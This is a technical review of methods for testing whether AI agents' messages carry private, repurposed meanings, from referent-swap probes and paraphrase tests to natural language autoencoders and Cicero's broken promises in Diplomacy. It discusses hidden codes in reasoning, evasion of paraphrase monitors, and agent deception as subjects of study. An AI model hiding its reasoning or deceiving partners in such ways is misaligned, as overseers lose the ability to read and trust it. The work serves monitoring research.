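The next table shows how many independent uses of a word the tester needs at each stage, using the threshold for 500 words. The first row gives the minimum number at which even a complete change can pass the threshold. The other two rows give the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

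| Share of uses with the new referent | Uses needed before and after |
|---|---|
| From 0% to 100% | 9 |
| From 5% to 50% | about 45 |
| From 5% to 20% | about 230 |

For a word that appears in one message in a thousand, the tester would need about 9,000 messages at each stage to reach the minimum, and about 45,000 for a change from 5% to 50%. If the agents are still available, the tester can save effort by choosing scenes likely to prompt the word.

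Some words are too rare to judge. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) estimates how much 17 words changed over time in online communities, but gives no confidence interval for words with only one pair of observations. In an extreme case from Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir, one speaker used 3,899 different words in 1,000 four-word messages about 17 concepts. Almost every word appeared only once, yet the listener was right 99% of the time.

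### Missing columns, word order and combinations

A word–referent table can reveal a new meaning only if it has a column for that meaning. In the cartoon game, "Mike has a hat" would look normal in a table of objects, since Mike always has a hat when the speaker sends that caption. The caption might also signal a darker picture, but the tester would see this only with a column for brightness. Carmeli, Belinkov and Meir likewise note that their method needs correct labels and a finite list of concepts.

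When referents vary continuously, a tester can compare typical referents instead of counts. *NeLLCom-Lex* does this by measuring how far the agents' prototype for each word is from the human prototype.

Another option is to compare the words that appear in similar contexts, without using referents. On MoltBook, a social network for AI agents, the five nearest neighbours of "agentscore" in one week included "reputation" and "trustscore", according to *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*. A week later, five different words had replaced them, including "moltbridge" and "agentvouch". Text alone can't show whether "agentscore" had changed its meaning or agents had only started discussing new services.

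Simple word counts also ignore order. "Attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon" contain the same words, so they add the same counts to the speaker's table. Hu, Gong and colleagues trained one listener that ignored word order and another that used it. Against a program that played without instructions, the first won 54.2% of games and the second 57.9%, so order seems to have carried some useful information. Simple counts ignore context too. One human instruction in their game was to make two more cavalry and "send them over with the other ones", and what "ones" refers to depends on what came before.

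Combinations of words can mislead the tester too. If a speaker uses "old crate" for barrels and "crate" alone for crates, the table will make it look as if "crate" has an unstable meaning and "old" means barrel. Counting pairs of words would reveal the pattern, but a vocabulary of 500 words has 250,000 possible ordered pairs, and most would be too rare to interpret.

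## Swapping referents to see what a word tracks

A word–referent table records which objects a word goes with, but not which feature of those objects the word depends on. If every red object in the agents' scenes is also large, the counts for "red" look the same whether the agents use the word for colour or for size. The two features are confounded, meaning that they always occur together, so more data of the same kind will not show which one the word tracks. The tester has to build scenes in which the features occur separately, such as a small red object next to a large blue one.

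Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, deliberately confounded color and shape. Their agent moved around a simulated room with two objects, received one word as its instruction, and earned a reward for bumping into the right object. The nonsense word "dax" always referred to a black pencil, and the agent encountered no other pencils or black objects. The researchers then gave it a choice between a blue pencil and a black fork.

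The agent's choice depended on the other words it had learned. It tended to choose the black fork after training on eight colour words and no shape words, and also after training on eight of each. It clearly preferred the pencil only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to shape, so an agent can respond perfectly to "dax" in training and still have learned a meaning that a person would not expect.

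"Referent-swap probe" is a descriptive name, not an established term, for tests that break such links by changing what a message refers to or by exchanging its words. Researchers have called similar tests counterfactual swaps, message interventions and conclusion reversals.

### Three probes

All three probes use frozen agents and start from rounds that the pair already wins.

Target exchange tests the speaker. The tester shows the speaker a target and a distractor (an object that the listener should not pick) and records its message. The tester then makes the distractor the new target, changes nothing else in the scene, and records the second message. To pass, each message must describe its own target and not the other object. A change in the message is not enough, because a speaker with a private code would change its message too.

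The words an English speaker needs also depend on the distractor. In *The division of labor in communication* (2018), people describing an object to a partner used 0.56 more words on average when another object of the same shape was present. Giving the same test scenes to a few human speakers would show which changes in wording to expect.

Target replacement tests the listener. The tester keeps the message, replaces the target with another object that fits the same literal description but differs in the suspected feature, and checks whether the listener still picks it. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that games with a single target can't show whether a message means "blue" or "blue circle". A listener that takes "blue" to mean a blue circle may still pick a blue square if nothing else fits better. Letting the listener pick several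 objects, or none, avoids this problem.

Word exchange also tests the listener. The tester keeps the scene, exchanges two words in the message, and checks whether the listener's choice moves to the object that the new message literally describes. The new message has to describe a different object, but Denamganaï notes that mechanically substituting a word does not guarantee that a claim becomes false. If the only red box is also the only large one, the instruction still describes the same box after "red" is changed to "large".

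### What each explanation predicts

Suppose one warehouse agent sends another instructions such as "take the red box, not the blue one". In all their training scenes, the red box was brighter than the blue one. The tester suspects that "take the red box" now means "take the brightest box", and that "take the blue box" means "take the darkest box". The tester uses usual scenes, which look like the training scenes, and reversed scenes, in which the blue box is brighter.

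The table gives the expected results before and after each change. Target exchange uses reversed scenes, and the target changes from the red box to the blue one. In target replacement, the request is for the red box throughout, but the tester replaces a bright red box with a red one darker than the blue box. Word exchange uses usual scenes and starts with a request for the red box.

| Explanation | Target exchange: box the speaker asks for | Target replacement: box the listener picks | Word exchange: box the listener picks |
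|---|---|---|---|
| The words are literal | "red", then "blue" | red, then red | red, then blue |
| "Red" and "blue" have exchanged meanings | "blue", then "red" | blue, then blue | blue, then red |
| Brightness carries the message | "blue", then "red" | red, then blue | red, then blue |
| The listener ignores the message | no prediction | depends only on the boxes | no change |

No single probe distinguishes all the possible explanations. Target exchange doesn't distinguish exchanged meanings from brightness in reversed scenes, and word exchange doesn't distinguish literal meanings from brightness in usual scenes. Target replacement separates these three explanations, but a listener that always picked a red box, whatever the message, would appear to use the words literally. Word exchange would show that this listener ignores the message.

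Real agents will follow any of these patterns only some of the time, so the tester needs two rates:

literal rate = (1/*N*) Σ [the listener picks the object that the words describe]

convention rate = (1/*N*) Σ [the listener picks the object that the suspected convention predicts].

A statement in square brackets again equals 1 if true and 0 if false, and the *N* rounds include only those in which the two predictions differ. With two boxes, the rates always add up to 1, so a listener that guesses looks the same as one that follows each reading half the time. Adding a third box that neither reading picks, such as a green one with a brightness between the other two, makes it possible to tell these listeners apart.

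Suppose the tester shows the listener 200 reversed scenes with three boxes, once with each version of the message.

| Message | Picks red (darkest) | Picks blue (brightest) | Picks green |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take the red box, not the blue one" | 38 | 150 | 12 |
| "take the blue box, not the red one" | 146 | 44 | 10 |

The literal rate is (38 + 44)/400 = 20.5%, and the convention rate is (150 + 146)/400 = 74%. The other 5.5% of choices fit neither reading.

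Sending both messages in the same scenes shows whether the listener uses them. A listener that ignores them picks the red box with probability *r* and the blue box with probability *b*, whichever message it receives, so its literal rate and its convention rate are both (*r* + *b*)/2. If it always took the brightest box, both rates would be 50%. The two rates for the tester's listener differ by 53.5 percentage points (with a standard error of about 4 points if the rounds are independent), so it must be using the message.

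Usual scenes can rule out exchanged meanings, but reversed scenes can't, because a listener that had exchanged the meanings would also choose the blue box when the message says "red". If the listener picks the named box in 372 of 400 usual rounds, or 93%, brightness explains its choices well and exchanged meanings don't. The tester still has to run target exchange on the speaker. If the speaker asks for "the red box" even when the red box is darker, only the listener has changed its reading, and the word is not repurposed.

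The same method could test whether brightness explains "Mike has a hat", by lightening one picture and darkening the other.

### Agents that could communicate about noise

A tester can also replace the target with something that has no recognisable content. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, did this with agents that used 100 invented symbols. The symbols had no literal meaning to begin with, so the experiment concerns what signals track in general rather than repurposed words.

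The speaker saw two pictures of different kinds of thing, such as a beaver and a bayonet, and sent one symbol to help the listener pick the target. In one version, both agents saw the same two pictures. In the other, the listener saw different pictures of the same two kinds of thing, which should have encouraged the agents to communicate about kinds of object instead of details of a picture. Only 19 of 100 training runs succeeded in this second version, compared with 96 in the same-picture game.

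The researchers then gave the best agents from each version random noise in place of pictures. Agents from the same-picture game succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 100% on new pictures in their own game. Agents from the different-picture game succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 83% in theirs. Guessing gives 50%. Noise contains no objects, so the agents could not have been relying on recognising them. The speaker's internal representations also matched the objects in the pictures poorly. Its representations of two avocado pictures were very different, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone were nearly identical.

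Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped which input was the target in 1,000 pairs of noise inputs. The speaker's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of them, which they took as a sign that it was comparing the two inputs rather than naming stable properties of either. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a speaker that named each input independently and used all 100 symbols equally often would also change its symbol in about 99% of pairs.

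However, the researchers report the same patterns with vocabularies as small as two symbols, where such a speaker would change its symbol only about half the time. If those patterns include the result of the target exchange, they support the researchers' interpretation. A more direct check would change only the distractor, since a stable name for the target should then stay the same.

*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests that the agents may have won by using something like a hash code, a short label computed from low-level details such as pixel values. *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni, 2021) describes a way to discourage this. The listener had to pick one picture out of 128, so guessing would succeed 0.8% of the time. Agents that trained on identical copies of each target could still communicate about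 noise, succeeding 43.4% of the time with separate vision networks and 84.7% with a shared one. When the speaker and listener trained on differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of the target, success on noise fell to 0.8%.

Success on real pictures also fell, from 91–93% to about 82%, so the more opaque code scored higher. Dessì and colleagues caution that failing on noise does not show that symbols have human meanings. Some symbols in the improved version stood for groups that no single English word covers, such as birds on branches.

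The noise test would also work for agents that use English words. If a pair could still win when no description fitted either input, its words would have to convey something beyond their literal meaning.

### Swapping messages between current models

Recent experiments on language models mostly edit the message, usually to measure how much one model influences another. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model passed its answer to a second model, which also had the evidence it needed to answer alone. The researchers reversed the first model's conclusion but kept its citations and step-by-step format. In all 11 combinations of model and question set, changing a correct conclusion to a wrong one lowered the second model's accuracy, and correcting a wrong one raised it.

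Lower accuracy alone could mean that the messages were distracting. Gong and colleagues therefore examined 82 cases in which a model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after reading the original message. In 77 of them, it had adopted the specific wrong answer in the message. They also checked whether answering a second time could itself cause errors. With one model on database queries, 17 correct answers became wrong after it read the message, compared with 2 when it answered again without a message.

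Small edits had less consistent effects. The reversed messages shared only 60% to 73% of their tokens with the originals. When the researchers changed just the final answer and one sentence stating the conclusion, the effect was statistically significant in four of nine combinations. A tester who swaps two words in a long message should therefore change every occurrence, or the rest of the message may outweigh the edit. These models had not trained together and wrote ordinary English, so the experiment shows what a swap can do when there is no known private convention.

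In *InstanceBench*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models that outline a described object in a photograph containing at least four objects of its kind. When they replaced the whole description with one of another object of that kind, between 90% and 94% of the outlines moved towards the new object, depending on the model. Yet when given two valid descriptions of the same object, the best of 22 specialised models outlined it well both times in only 59.6% of cases.

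So a listener can respond strongly to words and still misread many of them. A low literal rate is evidence of a private convention only if the wrong choices follow a pattern the convention predicts.

### How swaps can mislead

A listener may guess the right object from context without using the word being tested. Li and colleagues guarded against this by leaving out redundant clues. If a picture shows one woman in red among several men, "the woman in red" doesn't test whether the listener understands "red", because "woman" is enough to identify her. They would write "the person in red" instead.

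Control messages help measure what the listener does without the relevant information. For models that track an object in a video, *DISTRACT* (2026) compares a correct description with a generic instruction, an unrelated description from another video, and a description of the distractor. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) compares a language-model agent's original message with a blank, neutral text of the same length, and the same message delivered after the listener has committed to an action. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) uses a message from another test case, which has the usual form but the wrong content. If the listener does equally well with all of these, swapping two words can't tell us much about its vocabulary.

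The object that a swap should lead to may be a common choice even without the swap. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) ran into this problem when it replaced a model's internal record of one image with that of another. The model sometimes gave the second image's answer even without the replacement, so the useful figure was the difference between how often it gave that answer with the replacement and without it.

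Unnatural scenes can cause failures unrelated to meaning. A listener that understands "red" may still fail if a box is darker than any it has seen. Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues (2023), in *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks*, tested agents that exchanged lists of numbers about photographs. Removing or changing the colours, or resizing the pictures, reduced the agents' success much less than blurring did. In the warehouse example, the tester could darken both boxes by the same amount, which keeps the red one brighter. If success falls as much as it does in the reversed scenes, the darkness of the boxes is probably causing the failures.

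A swap can also change more than one feature. Darkening a red box may make it look brown, and a replacement box may differ in size or position as well as brightness. The safest design independently varies every feature the word might track. With two colours, two sizes and two levels of brightness, that takes eight kinds of box. Each extra feature with two values doubles the number, so the tester usually needs to limit the test to a few features.

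Vague words make it hard to decide what the literal meaning predicts. A box that is "large" beside one box may be "small" beside another, and people may disagree about whether a box is "dark". Testers can use clear cases, or ask people to pick an object and keep only the scenes where they agree.

Speakers can fail a target exchange just because they describe things badly. Wright and Suhr cite 2025 research in which vision–language models tended to include unnecessary details and often failed to identify the target uniquely. Testing a copy of the speaker frozen before joint training would show whether it already had this fault.

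A listener that does not respond when two words are exchanged may be ignoring word order rather than the whole message, as one listener in the strategy game did by design. People can also be less sensitive to this kind of change. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) draws on studies of brain activity during reading, in which people responded less to exchanged roles, such as customer and waitress, than to a replaced word. Those studies measured readers' expectations rather than their final understanding, so people given time to choose an object might do better. The tester can check this by giving the exchanged messages to people too.

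## Translating a message out and back again

A tester who swaps two words must already suspect them. A round-trip test rewrites the whole message instead. An outside interpreter, which can be a person or a model that had no part in the pair's training, reads each of the speaker's messages. It restates the message in other words or as a formal description, such as a form with fields for the object, its colour and its position. (A fixed program can turn the form back into a sentence.) The tester sends the restatement to the original listener and compares two success rates:

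round-trip loss = success with original messages − success with restatements.

Suppose the warehouse speaker writes "bring the crate" when it wants a barrel, and its listener has learned to fetch a barrel. The interpreter restates the message as "bring the wooden box with flat sides". If the listener still takes the restated words literally, it brings a crate and the round fails. The interpreter only has to understand English, whereas a held-out listener also has to be good at the game.

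In a variant of the test, the interpreter reconstructs what the speaker saw, for example by sketching the scene, instead of sending the message back to the listener. The tester then compares the reconstruction with the real scene. This shows which details were lost, and it works even with listeners that can't handle unfamiliar wording.

### A partner can undo the speaker's changes

The interpreter has to come from outside the pair of agents. A speaker might have rotated the meanings of three words, so that each word now means what the next one used to mean, and its partner might have learned to reverse the change.

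| Speaker sees | Message | Partner reconstructs | Outside reader reconstructs |
|---|---|---|---|
| crate | "barrel" | crate | barrel |
| barrel | "sack" | barrel | sack |
| sack | "crate" | sack | crate |

The partner is right every time, although every word in the middle is wrong.

The general proof takes one line. Let *S* be the speaker's rule for turning what it sees into a message, and *R* the partner's rule for turning the message back. Let σ be any one-to-one relabelling of messages, and σ⁻¹ its reverse. If the speaker applies σ after *S* and the partner applies σ⁻¹ before *R*, the whole trip is

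(*R* ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ *S*) = *R* ∘ *S*,

where ∘ means that the rule on the right comes first. The relabelling cancels, so any score that depends only on what went in and what came out stays the same. Denamganaï proves this for pairs of models that describe another model's internal state, and the French–English–German translation chain is a partial real case. An outside reader does not apply σ⁻¹, so nothing cancels and the wrong words lead to wrong reconstructions.

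An outsider who had learned σ could undo it too, so the interpreter, like human annotators, should not see the correct answers.

### Preserving the action or the belief

Even an honest interpreter has to decide what a restatement should preserve. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) faced this problem in *Translating Neuralese*, which studied agents that exchanged lists of 64 numbers, a code the paper calls neuralese. The researchers had no bilingual texts, only records of agents playing with agents and of people playing with people. A translation could preserve either what the listener does or what the listener believes about the speaker's situation.

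They show with a small example that the two can conflict. One language names each of three shapes, while the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The shape with few sides is large. Of the two with many sides, the hexagon is large and the other is small. The speaker says "hexagon", and the translator has two options.

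| Translation | What the listener believes | Chance of pulling the right lever |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | hexagon or the small shape, equally likely | 50% |
| "few" | the shape with few sides | 100% |

The translator must choose "few" to preserve the action, even though "few" is false, or "many" to preserve the belief as well as the second language allows.

Andreas and colleagues chose belief, because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as work with them. They write the listener's belief as the probability that the speaker saw *x*ₐ, given the message *z* and what the listener itself sees, *x*ᵦ:

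β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) = *p*(*x*ₐ | *z*, *x*ᵦ).

The mismatch between a message *z* and a candidate translation *z*′ is

*q*(*z*, *z*′) = Σ *p*(*x*ₐ, *x*ᵦ | *z*, *z*′) · D(β(*z*, *x*ᵦ) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*ᵦ)),

where the sum runs over the situations in which both messages are likely. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ β log(β/β′), which is zero when two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. The best translation is the one with the lowest *q*. In the shapes example, the divergence from "hexagon" is log 2, or about 0.69, for "many". For "few" it is infinite, because "few" rules out the truth.

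They also prove that preserving belief limits the loss of task reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, *q* is at most *D*, and the listener chooses the best action for its beliefs, the expected reward falls by at most √(2*D*). A mismatch of 0.02 can therefore reduce the expected reward by no more than 0.2. The bound is loose, and once *D* reaches 0.5 it allows a loss of 1, the largest possible, so it gives no protection in the shapes example.

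Andreas and colleagues tested the method on a game with colours, a game with photographs of birds, and a driving game in which two cars can't see each other. A listener read the translation of an agent's message and picked which of two situations the agent had been in. The table gives the success rates from *Translating Neuralese*, and guessing would score 0.50. The "usual phrase" is whatever people most often say in the situations where the agent sends that message.

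| Game | Random phrase | Usual phrase | Belief-based translation | People's own messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Birds | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Driving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The listener was a simple statistical model of a person, which agreed with real people 83% of the time on colours and 77% on the other two games. In the colour game it did slightly better with translated agent messages than with human ones. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agent had found a better strategy than people use. Alternatively, the translator may have chosen phrases that suited the model listener, because both learned English from the same kind of human data.

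The driving game also shows why task success can be a poor measure of a translation. In a second test, the researchers replayed recorded human drives and translated the human's messages for the agent. The agent could identify the human's situation 61% of the time with belief-based translation and 45% of the time with the usual-phrase method, which is no better than guessing. Yet the completion rate was 67% with both methods, and 64% even with random translations. If random messages do almost as well as real ones, a small round-trip loss is weak evidence that the translation preserved the meaning.

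### When the message already looks like English

A list of 64 numbers obviously needs translating, but most readers would take "bring the crate" at face value. The same formula can check whether that reading is right. The tester compares the agents' use of each English word with people's use of every word, instead of looking for an English phrase to match a vector.

In the warehouse counts, the speaker's "crate" went with a crate 9 times in 40 and with a barrel 31 times. Suppose people use each of the two words for its proper object 95% of the time. The divergence between the agents' "crate" and people's "crate" is then

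0.225 log(0.225/0.95) + 0.775 log(0.775/0.05) ≈ 1.80,

while the divergence from people's "barrel" is only about 0.18. The best English translation of the agents' "crate" is "barrel". A word whose closest human match is a different word is a good candidate for a repurposed word, provided that the listener shares the new sense.

This calculation requires records of what the speaker saw. When there are none, as in most language model logs, the tester can only reword the text and observe what happens.

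### Reading a paraphrase test

In a paraphrase test, the interpreter expresses the literal meaning of a message in different words. If the listener does worse with a faithful paraphrase, the original wording may have told it something that the literal meaning did not. A bad paraphrase causes the same drop, and so does a listener that is clumsy with unfamiliar phrasing. The tester therefore needs to paraphrase human-written messages on the same subjects in the same way, and subtract:

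excess loss = loss on the speaker's messages − loss on human messages.

Suppose a listener succeeds with 92% of the speaker's messages and 71% of their paraphrases, a loss of 21 points. With human messages, its success rate falls from 84% to 79%, a loss of 5 points. The speaker's messages therefore lose 16 points more than the human ones. If each rate comes from 400 independent rounds, the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the difference is too large to be explained by chance.

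Current agents perform worse when ordinary instructions are paraphrased. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) examines agents that must match a reworded name to an object they have come across. The paper tests whether the models simply didn't know the synonyms by showing them the full list of objects and asking, in five formats, which object each of 111 reworded names meant. The number of names the models got wrong in all five formats was too small to explain the drop in performance. An agent can evidently know what a phrase means and still fail to act on it correctly in the middle of a task.

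Sometimes the misunderstanding comes from another program rather than the listener. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a separate program tracked an agent's remaining steps by matching the wording of each request. When another model reworded the requests, the program sometimes reported that an outstanding step was already done or blocked, and the agent acted on that report. The agent understood the reworded requests when it read them directly in the transcript.

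The rewording in that experiment always kept the noun that named the step. This suited the experiment's purpose, but it would make a test for repurposed nouns useless. If the pair uses "crate" to mean "barrel", "fetch the crate" works as well as "bring the crate", so the loss is zero. The tester should list the suspect words and reject any paraphrase, including those of human messages, that contains them. Avoiding these words may be impossible with the small agents of 2019 to 2021, some of which had vocabularies of only a few dozen words.

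A paraphrase also preserves the speaker's choice of what to mention. If the message "Mike has a hat" signals a darker picture, "there is a hat on Mike's head" may signal it just as well. The paraphrase test would detect this convention only if the listener relied on the exact wording.

### Cutting out passages

Deletion is a cruder test because it removes a passage instead of rewording it. In 2025 Jose found that reasoning models sometimes write illegible passages in the middle of otherwise normal reasoning, and that removing these passages considerably lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller take this as a sign that the models could read text that people could not.

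Later evidence has weakened the case that such text is normal for these models. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of Jose's work on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. Both experiments used 100 difficult science questions with three attempts each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible the reasoning was. The main difference was the company that hosted the model. The share of reasoning that scored 7 or more for illegibility fell from 20.3% with the original host to zero with the new one, where only 0.5% scored 5 or more. Correct answers rose from 36.6% to 40.5%, and wrong ones fell from 40.3% to 28.8%. The most likely explanation is that the original host was running the model badly.

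Jose found this convincing but still thinks the models got some use out of the illegible text. Both positions can be right, because illegible text could help a model while legible reasoning helps it more. Deleting a strange passage shows whether the model does worse without it, but nostalgebraist did not test this. The comparison between hosts suggests that the model does better still when it reasons legibly. A tester who finds an apparent private code in a model's text should first run the model on another host.

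Another weakness of deletion is that it removes computing steps as well as content, because a language model does some computation for every token it reads or writes. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) separate the two effects by making three separate changes to the reasoning: removing it, paraphrasing it, and replacing it with equally long reasoning about an unrelated problem. The table shows how they expect each change to affect the probability of the model's original answer.

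| How the model uses its reasoning | Removed | Paraphrased | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| It relies on the ordinary meaning | falls | little change | falls |
| It relies on a code in the wording | falls | falls | falls |
| It needs only the extra computing steps | falls | little change | little change |
| It had settled on the answer beforehand | little change | no firm prediction | no firm prediction |

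Their paraphrase score compares the probability of the answer after the original reasoning, *p*, with its probability after the paraphrase, *p*′:

score = (log *p*′ − log *p*) / −(log *p*′ + log *p*).

A score of zero means no change, and a score near −1 means that the paraphrase did great damage. The score can mislead when the model starts out nearly certain. A fall from 0.90 to 0.50 scores −0.74, but a much smaller fall from 0.99 to 0.90 scores −0.83. Raw scores are therefore hard to compare between models, and Liu and colleagues compare each altered model with a healthy version of itself.

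To check that the tests work, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples for each of three puzzles. In the examples' reasoning, a fixed codebook replaced numbers and key terms with other words. The paraphrase score moved in the expected direction, and a second paraphrasing model gave similar results. The signal was clearest early in training and then weakened, most visibly on one puzzle. Of the recent experiments, this one is closest to repurposed words, but the researchers supplied the codebook and included it in the model's prompt. A code that two agents developed on their own might change fewer words and be harder to detect. Liu and colleagues also warn that removing or replacing reasoning can confuse a model just because the model has rarely seen such text.

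### Rewording explanations of a model's internal state

The cancellation problem now arises in a tool for inspecting language models. An activation is a list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one point in a text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The two copies are a speaker and a joint listener, and their reward is how closely the rebuilt activation *ĥ* matches the original *h*. The researchers report this as

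variance explained = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²,

where *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect copy scores 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. Their pairs, built from three Claude models, reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This measure doesn't require the English to be true or even readable. The researchers kept it readable by first training both copies on ordinary summaries and then penalising the speaker for moving away from that style. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points or translated them into French before passing them on. These changes all caused only small losses, which did not grow during training.

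Two other rewrites caused much larger losses. One cut each description to two or three sentences, and the other removed claims that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute both losses to missing information. That explanation is convincing for the summaries but less clear for the contradictions. Contradictory claims can't all be true, so the listener was getting information from some text that was literally false. That doesn't have to involve a private code, though. A description that names the wrong king from the right dynasty still points towards the right subject, and the researchers found that false claims related to the subject in this way helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones.

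The French translation may be a weaker test than it seems. It replaces nearly every word, but the listener was a copy of a multilingual model, which may represent "rouge" much as it represents "red", so a private sense of "red" could survive the translation.

A more direct check is to give the descriptions to an outside listener, as Denamganaï did with two openly available pairs, built from the models Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. Each pair's listener also read the other pair's descriptions. It had to pick the true account of a conversation from a set in which the other accounts had one or two claims altered. Gemma's listener did at least as well as Qwen's on Qwen's descriptions. It did better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, at least when the true account kept its original wording. Denamganaï concludes that the Gemma pair has some private conventions and finds none in the Qwen pair.

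However, Gemma's listener is also the larger network. If it is better at interpreting descriptions in general, it would score higher than Qwen's listener on the Gemma pair's descriptions, and its greater skill could mask a private convention in the Qwen pair's. Adding each listener's advantage on its own pair's descriptions would cancel a fixed difference in skill and give a better estimate of how much the pairs rely on private conventions.

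Private conventions were not the main problem. Denamganaï scored readers on a scale where 0% was their score with a description of the wrong conversation and 100% was a perfect score. A language model scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when it read the descriptions, and 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from than which claims about that conversation were true.

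Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a successful round trip shows only that a text contains enough information to pick out a state, even if it describes that state wrongly. An experiment by Zhang and Turner, which Denamganaï cites, supports this. They started one pair with implausible descriptions and trained it as usual. It explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard pair, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard pair.

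Studies disagree about whether longer training makes the descriptions less accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) found that descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026) tested whether descriptions help an auditor uncover hidden knowledge or fabrication. Every measure improved early in training, but some later got worse. A tester who has checked an early version of such a pair therefore needs to repeat the tests on the version people will use.

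## Comparing what agents say with what they do

When agents act as well as talk, a tester can compare their words with their own actions. An agent that writes "I'll take the crate" and then picks up a barrel may have broken its word, or it may no longer use "crate" for crates. An action-consistency check looks for such cases in four steps:

1. Select the messages in which the sender states what it will do.
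2. Write down the action that an outside reader would expect from each message, without looking at what happened next.
3. Record what the sender does.
4. Count the mismatches.

The result is

mismatch rate = (1/*N*) Σ [*a*ᵢ ≠ *c*ᵢ],

where *N* is the number of commitments, *c*ᵢ is the action that message *i* literally commits its sender to, and *a*ᵢ is the action the sender takes. (The instruction table from the strategy game compared a listener's actions with orders it had received.)

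Lu and colleagues use the term "functional drift" for language that results in unexpected actions. Their example, from a 2016 paper, is an agent that agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade. The term describes only the symptom, which either a lie or a repurposed word can cause.

### Cicero's promises

The most detailed check of this kind concerns Cicero, an agent that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and then submit their orders, which don't have to match what they promised. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Cicero won 20. The players exchanged 27,665 messages, of which Cicero sent 20,270.

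To find the promises, the researchers trained a parser that turns English into abstract meaning representation, a formal notation for who does what to whom. Human annotators first translated 8,878 utterances from earlier games into this notation. About half contained nothing about moves, and only 598 gave full details, because players leave out what the other person can see on the board. Training on these examples raised the parser's score from 22.8 to 61.9, on a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the annotators. Further changes, such as giving the parser the names of the sender and recipient, raised it to 66.6.

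A player breaks a commitment if they send a message committing to an action and that action is not among their final orders. Agreeing to someone else's proposal also counts as a commitment.

The table shows how often the detector flagged messages. The last two columns are this report's estimates of the true rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Rate | Estimate A | Estimate B |
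|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 0.55% | 0.51% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 0.42% | 0.25% |
| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| People to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 0.88% | 1.2% |

The estimates are needed because the detector makes many mistakes. Wongkamjan and colleagues compared it with expert judgements on 4,792 messages. It flagged 39, and the experts agreed with 20 of them, a precision of 0.51. It missed 8 of the 28 messages the experts identified, so its recall was 0.71. The detector wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless messages, but these were so common that the errors made up about half of all flags.

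Of the 53 flagged messages from Cicero to people, about 27 were therefore probably real broken commitments. The detector probably missed about 11 more, for a total of about 38. Estimate A applies this correction to every row, assuming that the same share of flags is wrong for each kind of sender. Estimate B assumes that the detector wrongly flags the same share of harmless messages in each row. People break commitments to each other about twice as often as Cicero breaks commitments to people under Estimate A, and about three times as often under Estimate B. The detector's precision is uncertain because it was estimated from only 39 flags, and its 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 0.66.

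In one game, Italy agreed to make a move "if Serbia gets dislodged", and the parser recorded a promise to move to Serbia. It also sometimes invented a move when a player answered only "Sure". A parser may misread the same phrase the same way every time, which would produce mismatches as regular as those from a repurposed word. People should therefore read the flagged messages before looking for a pattern in them.

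The detector also misses promises that don't name a move. In one game, Italy accepted an alliance with Turkey without promising any particular move, then deceived it.

Wongkamjan and colleagues were looking for deception, and their results do not show that Cicero repurposed any words. We can't learn how Cicero's partners understood its messages by counting broken commitments, even with a perfect parser.

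### Five causes of a mismatch

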